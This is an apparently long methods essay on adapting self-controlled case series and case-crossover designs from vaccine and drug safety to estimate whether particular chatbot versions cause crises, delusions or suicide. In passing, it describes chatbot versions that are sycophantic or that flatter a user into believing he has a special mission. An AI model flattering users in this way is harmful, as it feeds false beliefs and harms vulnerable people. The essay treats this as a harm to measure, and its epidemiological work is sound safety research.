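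Cuba gives oral polio vaccine mainly in national campaigns between February and April, which resembles releasing a model version to many people at once. Farrington and colleagues used Cuban data to test whether the vaccine causes intussusception, a bowel obstruction in infants that was somewhat more common in the first half of the year. With only age terms in the model, the relative incidence 29 to 42 days after a dose was 1.44. Adding a term for each calendar month reduced it to 1.15. Neither figure was statistically significant. The adjustment was possible because some children received doses outside the campaign months or in different months of the campaign.

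Age terms work in the same way and are standard in studies of small children, whose risks change from month to month. The form of the age term can change the estimate. In a French study of hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis that Whitaker and colleagues describe, the relative incidence was 2.11 with no age term, 2.00 with one-year age groups and 1.68 when the effect of age could take any shape. Adults barely age in a 60-day study of a chatbot, but time since first use could matter in a similar way. If harms are most likely in people's first weeks with the product, and an update arrives when many users are new, the statistical model needs a term for how long each person has been using it.

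### Windows for delayed and lingering effects

Exposed time is the period in which epidemiologists expect extra incidents, also called the risk window. It should cover the time when the harm would appear, which may be later than the use that caused it. It may therefore differ from the days on which a version was running. In the MMR study, it began 15 days after the injection because earlier research had shown that the illness takes about that long to appear.

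A badly chosen window can hide harm. Suppose the four-day update doubles the rate of crises while it is running and for seven days after the rollback. If the analyst counts those seven days as unexposed, the average unexposed rate rises by 12.5 per cent and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.78. If the rate instead doubles only in those seven days, the estimate is 0.89 and the update appears slightly protective.

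One remedy is to use several windows, each with its own θ. For the update, these might be its first two days, its last two days and the week after the rollback. Another is to leave out a washout period, a stretch after exposure when the effect may linger. Bots and colleagues use the term "transition windows" for both washout periods and induction periods, which cover the delay before an effect begins. Some analysts keep the washout in the model with a separate θ to see whether the risk returns to normal. A study of antidepressants and hip fractures did this. It divided treatment into days 0 to 14, days 15 to 42 and the remaining time on the drug, followed by two washout periods of about three months each. For the older tricyclic drugs, the relative incidence was 2.30 in the first window.

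Analysts should choose the windows, like the break date in a time series, before they look at the timing of the incidents. Farrington and colleagues simulated an exposure with no effect and searched the 25 seven-day windows in the following 30 days for a significant result. The search produced a false alarm far more often than the nominal 5 per cent of the time. For a chatbot, analysts could base the window on earlier case reports of how long a crisis takes to develop, then test it on a second set of incidents.

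### The self-controlled risk interval

A simpler version of the method, the self-controlled risk interval, compares one risk window with one control window of fixed length and ignores all other time. *Quantifying the Impact of Time-Varying Baseline Risk Adjustment* (Li, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2015) studies its use for rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, with a risk window of days 1 to 21 after vaccination (or only days 1 to 7) and a control window of days 22 to 42. The analysis includes only vaccinated children who had an incident in one of the two windows. The relative incidence is the number of incidents per day in the risk window divided by the number per day in the control window.

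For the faulty update, the control window could be the 14 days starting a week after the rollback, with the week between as a washout. If those 14 days had a proportional share of the unexposed incidents (26 of the 104), the estimate would still be 2.15, but the interval would widen from 1.27–3.65 to 1.16–4.01. However, the study would need less than four weeks of logs, and the underlying rate would have less time to change.

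Baseline risk can still change enough to matter. Babies' risk of intussusception varies over a few weeks of age, and in simulations by Li and colleagues, the method gave biased estimates with intervals that were too narrow when it didn't correct for age. One correction takes the pattern of risk by age from an earlier study, but it can understate the uncertainty because it treats that pattern as exact. The other estimates the pattern and the vaccine's effect together, which requires individual records from unexposed time.

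Choosing a suitable control window can remove some patterns over time without any modelling. Farrington and colleagues describe a study of antibiotic prescriptions in pregnancy whose control periods began exactly one year before and one year after each pregnancy began, so that the seasons matched. For an update that ran from Friday to Monday, a natural control window would be Friday to Monday in the surrounding weeks.

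### Blood clots after COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, doctors in several European countries reported that some people had developed rare clots in the veins that drain the brain after receiving the AstraZeneca vaccine. Hippisley-Cox, Patone and colleagues (2021) investigated this using a case series in *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination*. They linked England's vaccination register to hospital and death records from December 2020 to April 2021. Of the 29.1 million people who had received a first dose of the AstraZeneca or Pfizer vaccine, 119 went to hospital with this kind of clot.

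The researchers chose five risk windows in advance: the day of vaccination and days 1–7, 8–14, 15–21 and 22–28. They gave each calendar week its own term in the model because the pandemic was changing people's health and how hospitals worked. They also treated the 28 days before vaccination separately, since people often postpone vaccination after a hospital stay.

| Days after AstraZeneca vaccine | Relative incidence | 95 per cent interval |
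|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.51 | 0.12 to 2.19 |
| 8–14 | 4.01 | 2.08 to 7.71 |
| 15–21 | 2.15 | 0.96 to 4.85 |
| 22–28 | 0.60 | 0.14 to 2.55 |

The result for days 8–14 is based on 15 cases. A study of only the first week would have found no sign of the problem. The researchers estimated seven extra cases per 10 million people given the vaccine.

The study calculated about a hundred ratios for seven outcomes and three exposures, so some of its statistically significant results could easily be due to chance, such as the ratio of 1.06 for another type of clot after the Pfizer vaccine. The AstraZeneca result is harder to dismiss, because even the lower end of its interval is a doubling and researchers had reason to suspect this outcome beforehand. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues still called it a potential signal that needed confirmation.

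Publicity could also have inflated the count, if doctors who had read about the clots became more likely to record them in recently vaccinated patients. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only data up to 10 March 2021, around when the concerns became public. The estimates were similar but less precise. An analyst studying a chatbot could do the same by ending the observation period on the day before the first major news story.

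The study was possible because a national register held the date and brand of every vaccine dose, and because people received their doses over several months, so that in any week some were in a risk window and others were not.

### Harms that suit the method

The method works best for a harm that begins suddenly, has a reliable date and follows a temporary exposure. The shorter the exposure, the more precise the date has to be. Knowing the day is usually enough for an update that lasted four days, but a fault that lasted three hours would require the hour.

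| Harm | Onset | Dating | Exposure | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning after wrong advice on a dose | Hours | Hospital admission | A few days on a faulty version | Good |
| Files deleted by a coding agent | Minutes | System log | A few days on a faulty version | Good |
| Manic episode after long conversations | Days to weeks | First recorded symptom, often uncertain | Days, with a lingering effect | Possible, with delayed windows |
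| Depression after a year of daily use | Months | Diagnosis, often long after onset | Continuous | Poor |

A case series can handle a permanent exposure if its effect is temporary. Bots and colleagues point out that a vaccinated person stays vaccinated, but side effects such as a sore arm occur only in the first days. A version in service for a year could likewise suit a case series if it does most of its harm in the first week after people switch to it, perhaps because they trust it as they trusted its predecessor.

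Slow harms need other designs. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) sketch a study that would follow adolescent users and non-users over time to see whether a year of chatbot use leads to depression. They note that the chatbot would change between measurements. A case series is poorly suited to this question because the exposure hardly varies within a person and the illness has no clear first day. Even where a case series works, it measures only the short-term effect. Farrington and colleagues give the example of exercise. Regular exercise protects the heart, but a single bout of hard exertion can briefly raise the risk of a heart attack, and a self-controlled study would find only the brief rise. A case series could likewise find that a new version triggered crises in its first week without showing whether years of using chatbots leave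 people better or worse off.

Some of the most serious reported harms fit only part of the description. A suicide has a date, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that many people in the reported cases had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. If those messages span several months and five versions, a study with a short risk window will attribute the death to the last version, even if an earlier one caused the harm. Death also ends the person's use of the product, which violates one of the method's assumptions.

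## Where the case series fails when the exposure is a model version

A case series can give a wrong answer about a model version for three reasons. A release often reaches every user at once, whereas people get vaccinated on different dates. After a crisis, people may stop using the chatbot or switch to another model. The old version also rarely comes back.

### When everyone switches on the same day

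Suppose the old version serves every user for *u* days and the new version serves them for the next *v* days. Of *n* incidents, *x* happen after the switch. Everyone has the same *p* = θ*v* ÷ (θ*v* + *u*), so the likelihood is

L(θ) = (θ*v* ÷ (θ*v* + *u*))ˣ × (*u* ÷ (θ*v* + *u*))ⁿ⁻ˣ

It is largest when

θ = (*x* ÷ *v*) ÷ ((*n* − *x*) ÷ *u*)

This is the number of incidents per day after the switch divided by the number per day before it. As in the four-day example, personal records add no information beyond the totals.

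Let *g* be the factor by which everything other than the version changed the rate after the switch. It multiplies θ wherever θ appears, so the formula estimates the product θ*g*. Any data set is equally likely under a harmful version with θ = 1.5 and *g* = 1.4 as under a harmless version with θ = 1 and *g* = 2.1. More cases make the estimate of θ*g* more precise, but neither more cases nor calendar terms can separate θ from *g*.

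An analyst can still estimate θ by assuming that the underlying rate follows a smooth curve through the release date and attributing any sudden jump to the version. But an interrupted time series relies on the same assumption, and a second event in the same week would bias the estimates from both designs.

People who had a crisis but never used the chatbot can help estimate *g*. *Two assumptions of the prior event rate ratio approach for controlling confounding* notes that including untreated cases makes a case series more precise when other risks change over time. For a chatbot, these cases would show the effect of a season or a national news story, provided it affected users and non-users equally. They could not show the effect of a memory feature that the company launched on the same day as the model.

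Self-comparison still protects against a changing mix of users. Say a chatbot has a million users and 100 crises a month. On the day of a harmless release, 250,000 people join who are four times as likely to have a crisis, adding another 100 crises a month. The population rate rises from 100 to 160 per million users, so a time series would give a ratio of 1.6. In a case series, the newcomers have no unexposed time, so *p* is 1 whatever θ is and they contribute nothing to the estimate. The existing users had 100 crises in the month before the release and 100 in the month after, which gives the correct ratio of 1. A time series restricted to accounts opened before the release would give the same protection, however.

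### Crises that change which version a person uses next

A case series assumes that an incident does not affect the person's later exposure. This assumption often fails in medicine. Gault, Castañeda-Sanabria and colleagues (2017), in *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, reviewed 48 case series that met the method's basic requirements. An incident could affect later exposure in 38 of them, and the investigators had adapted the design in 32 of those 38.

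The direction of the bias is usually predictable. Whitaker, Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the assumptions of the self-controlled case series method*, explain that the estimate is too high if incidents make later exposure less likely and too low if incidents make it more likely.

| What happens after a crisis | Later exposure to the suspected version | Bias in the relative incidence |
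|---|---|---|
| The user quits before the new version arrives | Falls | Upward |
| The user goes back to an older model | Falls | Upward |
| The company suspends the account | Falls | Upward |
| A router moves the user to the suspected version because it is thought safer | Rises | Downward |

The errors can be large when an incident affects later exposure. In one set of simulations by Whitaker and colleagues, the true ratio was 2 and each person had one planned exposure. When 90 per cent of incidents cancelled any later exposure, the estimate rose to about 3.5. When 90 per cent of incidents led to an extra exposure within 15 days, it fell to just under 1, so a harmful version would appear to have no harmful effect.

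Routing after a crisis makes the receiving model look less harmful, and routing just before one makes it look more harmful, as in the earlier example. The analyst therefore needs to know when the crisis and the switch each happened.

Early symptoms can also affect exposure before anyone records a crisis. A person who is becoming manic may stay up all night and try the newest model. Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied a similar problem in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, using browsing records from consenting members of a commercial panel. Google searches were more frequent than usual after chatbot replies that followed recent browsing. They then picked moments when the same people had been browsing in a similar way but no reply had arrived. These dummy moments reproduced 76 per cent of the rise in searches, so most of the increase probably came from what people were already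 doing.

Comparing each person's searches just before and just after a reply did not solve the problem. Searches in the half hour after a reply fell to 0.48 times their level in the half hour before, but about four fifths of that drop also appeared around the dummy moments. Iannelli and Ai improved the comparison by matching each reply to moments with similar recent activity, but no test could confirm that the remaining difference was unbiased. The study measured searches within half an hour, not harm, so its percentages do not apply to psychiatric crises. The study does show that a comparison within one person can fail when that person chooses the moment of exposure.

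When a company switches everyone on one day, no user's state of mind influences the date, but the company cannot separate the version's effect from other changes over time. Voluntary upgrades spread the dates out but let distress influence them. A staggered rollout avoids both problems if its dates are unrelated to how users are doing.

### When cases leave before the switch

Suppose a new version is as harmful as the old one. In two periods of equal length, 100 people have a crisis before the switch and 100 have one after it. Of the first 100 people, 30 close their accounts before the new version arrives. They have no exposed time, so they contribute nothing to the likelihood. The study is left with 100 exposed crises and 70 unexposed ones, which gives a ratio of 1.43 when the true ratio is 1.

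If 30 of the later cases also leave right after their crises and the analyst ends their observation periods there, the estimated ratio rises further, to about 1.67, because their exposed time is too short for the number of incidents in it.

If the incident is death, such as suicide, a standard case series around a permanent update would give an infinite estimate of the relative incidence, even if the new version is harmless. People who died before the update were never exposed, so they drop out of the analysis. Everyone left died under the new version, so the likelihood keeps rising as the relative incidence rises.

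These examples involve a second assumption, that an incident does not affect how long researchers observe the person. Closing an account ends observation if the company's own logs are the only source of incidents, but not necessarily if hospital records continue. According to Whitaker and colleagues, the direction of the bias from violating this assumption depends on when the exposure occurs. In their simulations, the largest upward errors came from exposures that ran to the end of the observation period, as a permanent update does.

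Whitaker and colleagues check for this bias by comparing people whose observation ended early with people whose observation ran to the planned end. They illustrate the test with antipsychotic drugs and stroke, which often kills within months. Observation ended early for 5,218 of the 6,789 patients.

| Patients | All cases | Observation ended early | Observed to the planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
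| Without dementia | 1.42 | 1.63 | 0.91 |
| With dementia | 3.42 | 3.47 | 3.11 |

The result for patients with dementia hardly changes when the analysis includes only patients whom researchers followed to the end. The apparent effect in the other patients disappears under the same restriction, so deaths may have produced it. For a chatbot, an analyst could similarly compare people who left after a crisis with people who stayed. A ratio above 1 only among those who left would be weak evidence that the version caused harm.

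The analyst can correct this by keeping the users who left and using their planned end of observation. In the first example, this restores the 30 missing cases and gives 100 ÷ 100 = 1. But users who left for unrelated reasons need different treatment, because they would have left even without a crisis. If 10 per cent of all users leave at the switch because of a price rise, the new version will have only 90 incidents. The analyst should end those users' observation when they left, which removes ten earlier cases and leaves 90 against 90. Using their planned end of observation would keep those ten cases and give a false ratio of 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9.

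It is often unclear why someone left. Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues (2022), in *A modified self-controlled case series method for event-dependent exposures*, faced this problem with deaths in a French study of COVID-19 vaccination and bleeding strokes. Of the 2,894 patients, 927 died during the 96-day study, half of them within four days of the stroke. When the researchers treated every death as caused by the stroke, the relative incidence was 1.07. When they treated every death as unrelated, it was 0.57, falsely suggesting that the vaccine was protective. They then attributed deaths to the stroke only if they came within a set number of days, and varied that number. Any cut-off of eight days or more gave nearly the same answer as treating all deaths as stroke-related. A company could likewise vary the number of days within which it attributes an account closure to a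 crisis.

### Delayed exposures and pre-exposure windows

Some people postpone an exposure after an incident instead of avoiding it. Parents may delay a vaccination after their child has a convulsion, and a user who has had a crisis may put off installing an update. The usual sign is a dip in incidents just before exposure. Analysts often add a pre-exposure window, which gives the days before exposure their own term in the statistical model so that they no longer count as normal unexposed time.

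*Delayed Exposures and Pre-Exposure Periods in Self-Controlled Case Series Studies* (Whitaker, Ghebremichael Weldeselassie and Farrington, 2026) shows that this can create a bias where none existed. In its example, each person has a 100-day observation period and a ten-day risk window, and the exposure has no effect. Any incident in the ten days before a planned exposure delays that exposure.

| Where the delayed exposure falls | No pre-exposure window | Ten-day pre-exposure window |
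|---|---|---|
| Within the observation period | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| After the observation period ends | 1.13 | 1.00 |

If the delay is short, each person still has ten exposed days and 90 unexposed ones, so the estimate remains correct. Excluding a pre-exposure window then removes ten unexposed days that contain no incidents, which makes the rate in the other 80 days look too high. If the delay is long, people whose incidents fell just before the planned date have no exposed time and drop out. They account for a ninth of the unexposed incidents, so losing them raises the ratio to 9/8. Excluding the window corrects this because it also removes a ninth of the unexposed days.

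In practice, some delays are short and others are long. If incidents can delay exposure for *x* days and a share φ of the delays run past the end of observation, the best window is *x*φ days long. Researchers can estimate *x* from the dip, but they usually have to guess φ. Whitaker and colleagues therefore recommend first running the analysis without a window. If it shows no increase in risk, long delays cannot be the reason, because they push the estimate upwards. If it shows an increase, the analyst should repeat it with a window of *x* days, which is the worst case.

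A longer observation period also reduces the problem. In their simplified model, the relative error is at most

*x* ÷ (*b* − *d* − *x*)

where *b* is the length of the observation period and *d* is the length of the risk window. If a crisis can delay an update for 14 days and the risk window is also 14 days, the error could reach 44 per cent in a 60-day study but only about 4 per cent in a year-long one. Frequent AI releases make the longer study difficult, because a year may include several other versions.

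A short pre-exposure window cannot correct for people who quit permanently. In the French stroke study, the dip in strokes before vaccination lasted at least 40 days, and some patients may have cancelled vaccination. With no pre-exposure window, vaccination appeared to raise the risk of stroke. The estimate fell as the researchers lengthened the window, and when the window covered all the time before vaccination, vaccination appeared to lower the risk. Both results were statistically significant, so the choice of window could have determined the conclusion.

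Another approach, which Whitaker and colleagues suggest for vaccines, is to analyse people by appointment date instead of injection date. A rollout schedule provides the equivalent date for a model version, since it shows when each user was due to receive it, including users who quit before then. But if everyone had the same planned date, the estimate would again be a ratio of total counts, which can't separate the effect of the version from that of calendar time.

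### The model for people who never come back

When people may avoid exposure permanently, researchers can use an extended model that ignores a person's exposure after the first incident, so it doesn't matter whether a user quit, switched or came back a month later. The model reweights the remaining records to estimate what would have happened if nobody could be exposed after an incident. Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues showed that it also works when incidents cause death, provided the analyst uses the planned end of observation. The Dutch study *COVID-19 vaccination and short-term mortality risk* applies this approach with death as the outcome.

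A real effect can still be detected after correcting the bias. Whitaker and colleagues give the example of influenza vaccination and Guillain–Barré syndrome in Italy, where only one of 174 patients received the vaccine after falling ill. The standard method gave a relative incidence of 7.97 for the second week after vaccination. The extended model reduced it to 5.82 (95 per cent interval 2.68 to 12.63), which is still strong evidence of harm.

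The extended model needs data on people who had an incident but were never exposed, whom the standard method can often leave out. Some of these people avoided exposure because of the incident, so excluding them restores the bias. In simulations by Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues, a true ratio of 2 was estimated as about 3.3 when the analysis included only people whose incidents followed vaccination. A company that deletes the records of people who close their accounts would create the same problem.

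This method needs a risk window with a known end, but a permanent model update may keep causing harm for as long as people use it. The analyst could study only the first two weeks after the switch, assuming that the risk then returns to normal. In its current form, the method can adjust for age and season but not for other changing risks, such as hours of use. It also gives less precise results than the standard method because it discards information. In the simulations, it was 63 to 77 per cent as efficient when incidents did not affect exposure.

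### Starting observation at the switch

A simpler fix is to ignore everything that happened before exposure. If each person has only one exposure and observation starts at that point, no incident in the study can affect whether the exposure happens.

Douglas, Peh and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study coronavirus infections after sports events and festivals in England in 2021. A positive COVID-19 test would have kept people away, so the study covered only the days after attendance. The researchers compared positive tests on days 3 to 9, when infections caught at an event would appear, with positive tests on days 1, 2 and 10 to 16. For large outdoor events without seats, the ratio was 3.31. But negative tests also rose, by a factor of 1.95, because people tested more often soon after these events. Dividing 3.31 by 1.95 to adjust for the extra testing gave 1.70.

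An equivalent chatbot study could compare the first week after the switch with the following three weeks. It would show whether incidents cluster soon after people change version, but not whether the new version is more harmful than the old one. If the new version doubled the risk for as long as people used it, the ratio of the incident rates in the two periods would be 1. If it tripled the risk in the first week and doubled it afterwards, the ratio would be 1.5. When everyone switches on the same day, their first weeks also fall in the same calendar week, so a news story that week could produce the same cluster of incidents.

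### Repeated incidents and common harms

The standard model treats one person's incidents as independent, but one psychiatric crisis can lead to another. Suppose that, in two equal periods, hospitals record 72 admissions under the new version and 48 under the old one. The ratio is 1.5, with an interval of 1.04 to 2.16. If each patient was admitted three times in the same week, these records represent 24 people under the new version and 16 under the old one. The ratio is still 1.5, but the interval widens to 0.80 to 2.82, which includes 1, the value that would mean no effect.

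Researchers usually handle incidents that are not independent by counting only the first or by merging admissions that belong to the same episode. Some studies of convulsions, for example, treat readmissions within 72 hours as one episode. *Contrast-Associated AKI in Hospitalized Adults With Sickle Cell Disease*, a study of kidney injury, plots the gaps between episodes and repeats its analysis with first episodes only. A chatbot study could do both, and a cluster of short gaps would suggest that the admissions are not independent.

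Counting only each person's first incident works well when incidents are rare. When they are common, many people have their first incident before the switch, so fewer can have a first incident under the new version. Whitaker, Steer and Farrington (2018) calculate in *Self-controlled case series studies* that the relative error is at most about half the cumulative incidence, which is the expected number of incidents per person over the observation period. If that number is below 0.1, the error is at most about 5 per cent.

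Psychosis would easily meet this condition, but a milder harm such as lost sleep might not. With 0.15 expected incidents per person in each of two equal periods, a harmless update would produce an estimated ratio of 0.86 instead of 1. The bias is downward because the exposed period comes last when an update is permanent. If observation starts at exposure, the bias is upward. Adding terms for age or calendar time usually reduces the bias, but calendar effects can't be separated from the update's effect if everyone switches at once.

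### Harms that build up slowly

Gault and colleagues warn that uncertain onset dates make self-controlled designs unreliable for conditions such as depression. A delusion that grows through months of conversation also has no clear onset date, and the analyst may not know how much of it to attribute to earlier use.

Suppose many people start talking to a chatbot for an hour a day on 1 January, when the company introduces a memory feature. If delusions tend to become serious after about 100 hours, many crises will occur around 10 April. A harmless version released that week will appear to have caused them. Comparing people with themselves does not remove this bias, because accumulated hours change over time. If people started on different dates, the analyst could adjust for accumulated hours. If they all started together, everyone would have the same accumulated hours on any given date, and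 the analyst could not separate the effect of those hours from the effect of calendar time.

Researchers could choose a related outcome with a clearer date, such as the first call to emergency services or the first night without sleep. They could also look for the first message in which a user reports acting on a false belief, as long as the people reading the messages do not know which version was in use. These outcomes are narrower than "delusion", so a study of emergency calls could show that a version triggered acute crises but would miss people who became steadily more isolated.

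Emotional dependence on a chatbot is especially hard to study because heavy use is one of its main signs. A rise in hours could be part of the harm, and dividing incidents by hours of use would then hide some of the version's effect. Following comparable groups over several months, as Parikh and colleagues propose for depression, would suit this question better than a case series.

### Effects that outlast the version

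The case series suits a temporary exposure only if the effect ends within a known time. Denz and colleagues list this among the assumptions their method shares with the case series, along with a risk window that is the same for everyone. Saved memory can make a chatbot's effect last longer. If a flattering version tells a man that he has a special mission, and the product stores this as a fact about him, the next version may repeat it. He may also keep believing it without further encouragement.

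In the four-day example, a doubled rate that lasted seven days after the rollback reduced the estimate from 2 to 1.78. If the faulty version runs in the middle of the 60-day study and the rate stays doubled for the remaining 28 days, the estimate falls to 1.33. Using only the 28 days before the release as unexposed time gives the correct estimate of 2, provided nothing else changed. But this discards the later comparison period, which could have helped rule out a steady upward trend.

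Carry-over can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a new version halves the risk, but the effects of the old one continue for the first half of the new version's period. The relative incidence will be 0.75 instead of 0.5. An analyst could check week by week whether the rate keeps falling, but fading press coverage would produce a similar pattern.

Records of memory settings could help explain how the effect persists. If crises fall immediately after a rollback among people with memory switched off, but slowly among people with it switched on, saved memory is a plausible reason for the slower decline. People choose this setting themselves, so the groups may differ in other ways. Companies can delete stored memories for a test but cannot reset a user's beliefs, and nobody knows how long a washout period for beliefs would need to be.

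A permanent update has a related problem, because no unexposed time follows it. If another version replaces it, that version may have the same fault. Days with the replacement are a suitable comparison only if it carries roughly the same risk as the original version. Even then, the result measures only the difference between two versions. According to Altman, GG was already too sycophantic, so a ratio near 1 for HH compared with GG could mean that both were harmless or equally harmful.

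### What routine checks can detect

Researchers can set limits for these checks before they see the result. *Single studies using the SelfControlledCaseSeries package* (Schuemie, Suchard and Ryan, 2025), a guide to software for case series, gives four such limits.

| Assumption | Check and limit | After a simultaneous switch |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents are rare | Fewer than 10% of people have one | Works normally if the company counts all users |
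| Incidents do not affect exposure | Ratio just before exposure is between 0.80 and 1.25 | Also reacts to anything else that happened just before the release |
| Incidents do not end observation | Ratio just before observation ends is between 0.50 and 2.00 | Can detect people leaving after a crisis if their observation ends then |
| The model accounts for time trends | Average monthly mismatch between actual and expected incidents is no more than a factor of 1.10 | Can pass even when the version's effect is wrong |

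The last check cannot solve the identification problem, because all models with the same θ*g* predict the same monthly counts and therefore pass or fail together. A check of incidents just before exposure also misses people who quit and were never exposed. Comparing how many users leave in the month after a crisis with how many other users leave in the same month would detect these departures more directly.

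*Active Safety Surveillance Using Real-World Evidence (ASSURE) Implementation*, a framework for drug-safety studies, hides results from researchers until the analysis passes its checks. This would be a sensible rule for a company studying its own model, since it prevents staff from relaxing a check after seeing an inconvenient result.

Small studies can pass the guide's check too easily, because three of its four limits count as exceeded only if the difference is statistically significant. Whitaker and colleagues studied 35 children with a bleeding disorder and found no cases in the 25 days before MMR vaccination, which suggested that parents or doctors had postponed some injections. In the 61 days before vaccination, the ratio was about 0.50, well below the limit of 0.80, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.13 to 1.86, so the study would have passed. When the researchers gave those 61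 days their own term, the relative incidence after vaccination fell only from 3.23 to 2.72, and its interval stayed above 1. This second analysis is stronger evidence for the finding than a pass would have been.

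## Case-crossover designs: which version was in use just before the harm

A case-crossover study compares the version a person was using just before an incident with the version the same person was using at another time. If every comparison time comes before the incident, the results aren't biased when the person later quits, switches models or dies, as they can be in a case series, provided the earlier logs survive. Bots and colleagues therefore consider the design better suited to events that are often fatal, which for chatbots would include suicide. The design's main weakness is that it gives wrong answers when exposure is rising or falling across the population, and use of a new version usually rises fast.

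The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced the case-crossover design in 1991 to study short-lived triggers of sudden events. Researchers soon used it to test whether exertion, anger or cocaine could set off a heart attack.

### Counting only the people who changed version

The analyst chooses a hazard window just before the incident, such as the previous two days, and a comparison window of the same length, such as the same two days a week earlier. In an invented study of 300 people who had a crisis, the logs might show this:

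| Hazard window | Comparison window | People |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Old version | 48 |
| Old version | New version | 30 |
| New version | New version | 90 |
| Old version | Old version | 132 |

The 222 people who used the same version in both windows drop out of the analysis, because the version cannot explain why their crisis came in one window and not the other. For each of the remaining 78 people, epidemiologists call the two windows a discordant pair.

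With equal exposed and unexposed time, the case series formula gives the probability that such a person was using the new version when the incident happened:

θ ÷ (θ + 1)

If *b* people used the new version only in the window just before the incident and *c* people used it only in the comparison window, the estimate of θ is *b* ÷ *c*. Here it is 48 ÷ 30 = 1.6. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/48 + 1/30) = 0.233, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.01 to 2.52. Researchers report the estimate as an odds ratio because it compares the odds of exposure in the two windows.

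Because the design drops so many people, it needs many cases. A study needs about 190 discordant pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5. If 26 per cent of people change version between the windows, as in the example, getting that many pairs takes about 750 cases.

The interval does not account for a bias that Shahn and colleagues found in the design. This bias arises when the version has a real effect and something else, such as a history of mania, strongly affects a person's risk at both times.

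### Mobile phones and car collisions

*Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997) is the best-known case-crossover study of a consumer technology. It covered 699 drivers in Toronto who had a mobile phone and had been in a collision that caused substantial damage but no injuries. Billing records gave the time of every call. The hazard window was the ten minutes before the collision, and the main comparison window was the same ten minutes on the previous day.

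170 drivers used their phones in the hazard window before the collision, and 37 used them in the comparison window the day before. Thirteen used their phones in both windows. That leaves 157 drivers who phoned only in the hazard window and 24 who phoned only in the comparison window, a ratio of 6.5.

Some drivers, however, had not driven the day before, so they could not have phoned at the wheel then. In a pilot survey of 100 people, 35 per cent had not driven in the comparison window. Redelmeier and Tibshirani therefore multiplied their result by 0.65, which gave 4.3, with an interval of 3.0 to 6.5. They also traced 72 drivers who were confident that they had driven in both windows, for whom the ratio was 7.0 (3.7 to 15.5). This higher ratio does not suggest that the correction was needed, but its interval includes 4.3, and the drivers were recalling ordinary journeys from more than a year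 earlier.

A chatbot study would have the same problem. Most people in it will have used the chatbot shortly before the incident, because otherwise nobody would have linked the two. Some of them will not have used it in the comparison window. If 35 per cent did not, and the analyst counts them as unexposed, a harmless version will look at least 1.5 times as risky as it is. The simplest remedy is to include only people who used the chatbot in both windows.

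Errors in the recorded collision times could also have produced a false result. After the collision, 39 per cent of the drivers phoned the emergency services. If the recorded time was a few minutes late, such a call would have appeared to come before the collision. Redelmeier and Tibshirani compared the driver's statement, the police record and the emergency calls, and used the earliest time when these disagreed. The ratio was 4.0 for collisions with exact times and 4.5 for the rest, so late recorded times probably explain little of the result. People in a crisis may also turn to a chatbot for help, and an analyst who dates the crisis by the hospital admission could mistake those conversations for its cause.

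Redelmeier and Tibshirani could not exclude emotional stress, which might make people phone more and drive worse. Two of their results make it less convincing as a full explanation:

| Calls counted | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Outgoing only | 3.8 |
| Incoming only | 3.0 |
| Within 5 minutes of the collision | 4.8 |
| More than 15 minutes before it | 1.3 |

Drivers do not decide when other people call them, and a stressful day would probably have produced extra calls half an hour earlier too. For a chatbot, an analyst could similarly compare versions that users chose with versions that the system assigned.

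Selective participation can also bias the estimate. Of 1,064 drivers who said they had a phone, 742 agreed to take part. If those who had been on the phone were more likely to refuse, for fear of liability, the study understated the risk. A study of a notorious chatbot version would probably overstate the risk, because families and journalists would be more likely to report a crisis that followed its use.

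### Choosing the comparison window

A comparison window that lies too close to the incident can hide an effect completely. Takeuchi, Shinozaki and Matsuyama (2018), in *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series, case-crossover design*, simulated a drug that tripled the risk of an incident for 15 days. With 15-day windows, the method gave the right answer. With adjacent five-day windows, the average estimate was 0.99, which means almost no effect. Patients who had started the drug six to ten days before the incident were still at triple the risk, but the analysis treated their exposure as the baseline.

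Analysts therefore leave a gap long enough for the effect to fade. Bots and colleagues describe a British study of certain antibiotics and damage to the aorta, the body's main artery. Its hazard window was the 60 days before hospital admission, and its comparison window was an earlier 60 days, separated by a 30-day gap. A chatbot study would have to guess how long a flattering version's influence lasts, and a long guess has a drawback, because a longer gap gives use of the new version more time to grow between the windows.

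The windows should also match in time of day and day of the week, because people may use chatbots differently at night and at weekends. A crisis in the early hours of a Sunday should be compared with the early hours of another Sunday. Redelmeier and Tibshirani repeated their analysis with four other comparison days, including the last working day and the same day a week earlier, and got similar results.

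Using several comparison windows per person makes the estimate more precise but can introduce another error. Kubota and Kelly (2023) simulated patients who took a drug for 60 days or more, with a true ratio of 4.0, in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*. The standard regression gave estimates as high as 7.8 because it treats the weeks as unrelated, when a patient who takes a drug one week usually takes it the next. The Mantel–Haenszel method, an older formula for combining matched comparisons, removed the error. Chatbot studies would need the same precaution, because someone who uses a model on Monday will probably use it on Tuesday.

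Comparison windows on both sides of the incident can cancel a steady trend. For example, a router might pick each user's version at random every day, while the share of users given a new, harmless version rises from 30 per cent a week before a crisis to 40 per cent on the day and 50 per cent a week after.

| Comparison | New version on the day only | New version on the other day only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
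| A week before | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 1.56 |
| A week after | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

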